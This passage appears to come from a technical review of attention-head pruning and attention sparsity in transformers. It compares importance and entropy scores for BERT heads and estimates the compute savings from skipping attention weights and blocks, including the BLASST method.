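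$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_h}\right|$$

In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) compared this score with attention entropy on BERT-base models fine-tuned for eight language tasks. They removed heads at random, starting with the most focused, or starting with those with the lowest importance scores. They also tried a combined score that protects important or focused heads. The intact models averaged 86.8.

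| Heads removed | Random | Most focused first | Least important first | Lowest combined score first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85.7 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 50% | 69.8 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Removing the most focused heads did more damage than removing heads at random once 30% of heads were removed, which suggests that focused heads matter more on average. Removing the most focused 10% did slightly less damage than removing a random 10%. That 10% could include heads that put almost all their attention on [SEP], but Choi and colleagues did not separate heads by which tokens they attend to.

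The averages also don't show how results differed between tasks. With 30% of the heads removed, removing focused heads first was worse than removing heads at random on six of the eight tasks. With 50% removed, it was worse on only three, but by enough to lower the average. The table has no row for removing the broadest heads first, the natural counterpart.

In BERT, focus therefore predicts importance poorly, and the gradient score predicts it much better. Adding entropy to the gradient score raised performance by 0.1 points at 10% pruning and 1.9 points at 50%. Choi and colleagues tuned the balance between the gradient score and entropy for each task and amount of pruning, so some of that gain may come from the tuning.

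### Weights removed and time saved

Setting 80% of BERT's attention weights to zero can save only a small part of its arithmetic, most of which takes place in the feed-forward networks and in the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) reports that the two multiplications involving every pair of tokens, one for the attention scores and one for the weighted sum of values, make up 3% of BERT-base's operations at 128 tokens and 10% at 512. At 4,096 tokens, far beyond BERT's limit, they would make up 46%.

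Removing weights after the softmax can save only the weighted sum, which is half of this. From the same counts, one can work out the largest possible savings:

| Tokens | Both multiplications, share of all operations | Saved by removing 80% of the weights | Saved by using constant averages in half the heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 3% | 1% | 9% |
| 512 | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 4,096 | 46% | 19% | 16% |

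Replacing attention weights with constant averages saves more computation at BERT's usual input lengths, because a head with fixed weights needs no queries or keys. *Optimizing Inference Performance of Transformers on CPUs* (2021) found that BERT spends the vast majority of its running time multiplying vectors by learned matrices, so attention weights account for only a small part of that time.

Attention causes more memory traffic than its operation count suggests. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* attributes 20% of BERT's memory accesses at 512 tokens to attention's two matrix multiplications, and another 37% to the softmax and other steps that do little arithmetic but move a lot of data.

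Ji and colleagues estimated that specialised chips could cut the arithmetic for attention matrices by 80% and their memory use by up to 96%. They did not measure any savings. They stored the rounded weights at full precision because they only wanted to know how many different values a model needs. The 96% figure matches storing a fifth of the weights in 3 bits instead of 16, ignoring the space needed to record which weights they are. The 80% figure can't apply to the attention scores, because the chip would still have to compute them.

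Some chip designs avoid this by predicting which pairs of tokens will matter. *Designing Spatial Architectures for Sparse Attention* (2025) explains that they use a little computation to estimate the relevance of every pair, then do the precise calculation only for those that look relevant. The estimate takes time and can miss a relevant pair.

Ordinary graphics processors have a different problem. They work on blocks of weights, and they must compute a whole block even if only one of its weights is large. If 80% of the weights in a row were negligible but scattered at random, a run of 16 weights would be entirely negligible only 3% of the time. The small weights in real attention are less scattered than that, because attention has stripes and diagonals.

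*BLASST* (Yuan, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) skips blocks of the attention matrix in text-generating models with long inputs. It processes each row block by block and tracks the highest score so far. If a new block's highest score is lower by more than a set gap, it skips computing the softmax for that block, loading its value vectors and multiplying by them. Skipping 71.9% of the blocks made attention up to 1.52 times as fast while the model processed its input, and skipping 73.2% made it up to 1.48 times as fast while the model generated text.

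The first figure is close to what arithmetic alone would predict. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (2025), which describes a similar method, notes that the multiplication the method skips takes as much computation as the one for the scores, which it still has to do. If each is half the work, skipping 71.9% of one leaves 64% of the total, for a speedup of 1.56. Skipping every block would at most double the speed. These speedups are for attention alone, so the gain for the whole model is smaller.

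The right cutoff again depends on the length of the text. To skip 75% of blocks, Yuan and colleagues needed a gap of about 9.2 between scores at 8,000 tokens and 11.5 at 64,000, so the cutoff fell from a ten-thousandth of the largest weight so far to a hundred-thousandth. Their explanation, that average weights shrink as rows get longer, can't be the whole reason, because their test compares two scores in the same row, and the row's total doesn't affect the ratio of the corresponding weights. Accuracy held up until they skipped about 60% to 70% of the blocks, then dropped sharply, at much the same point for different tasks and lengths.
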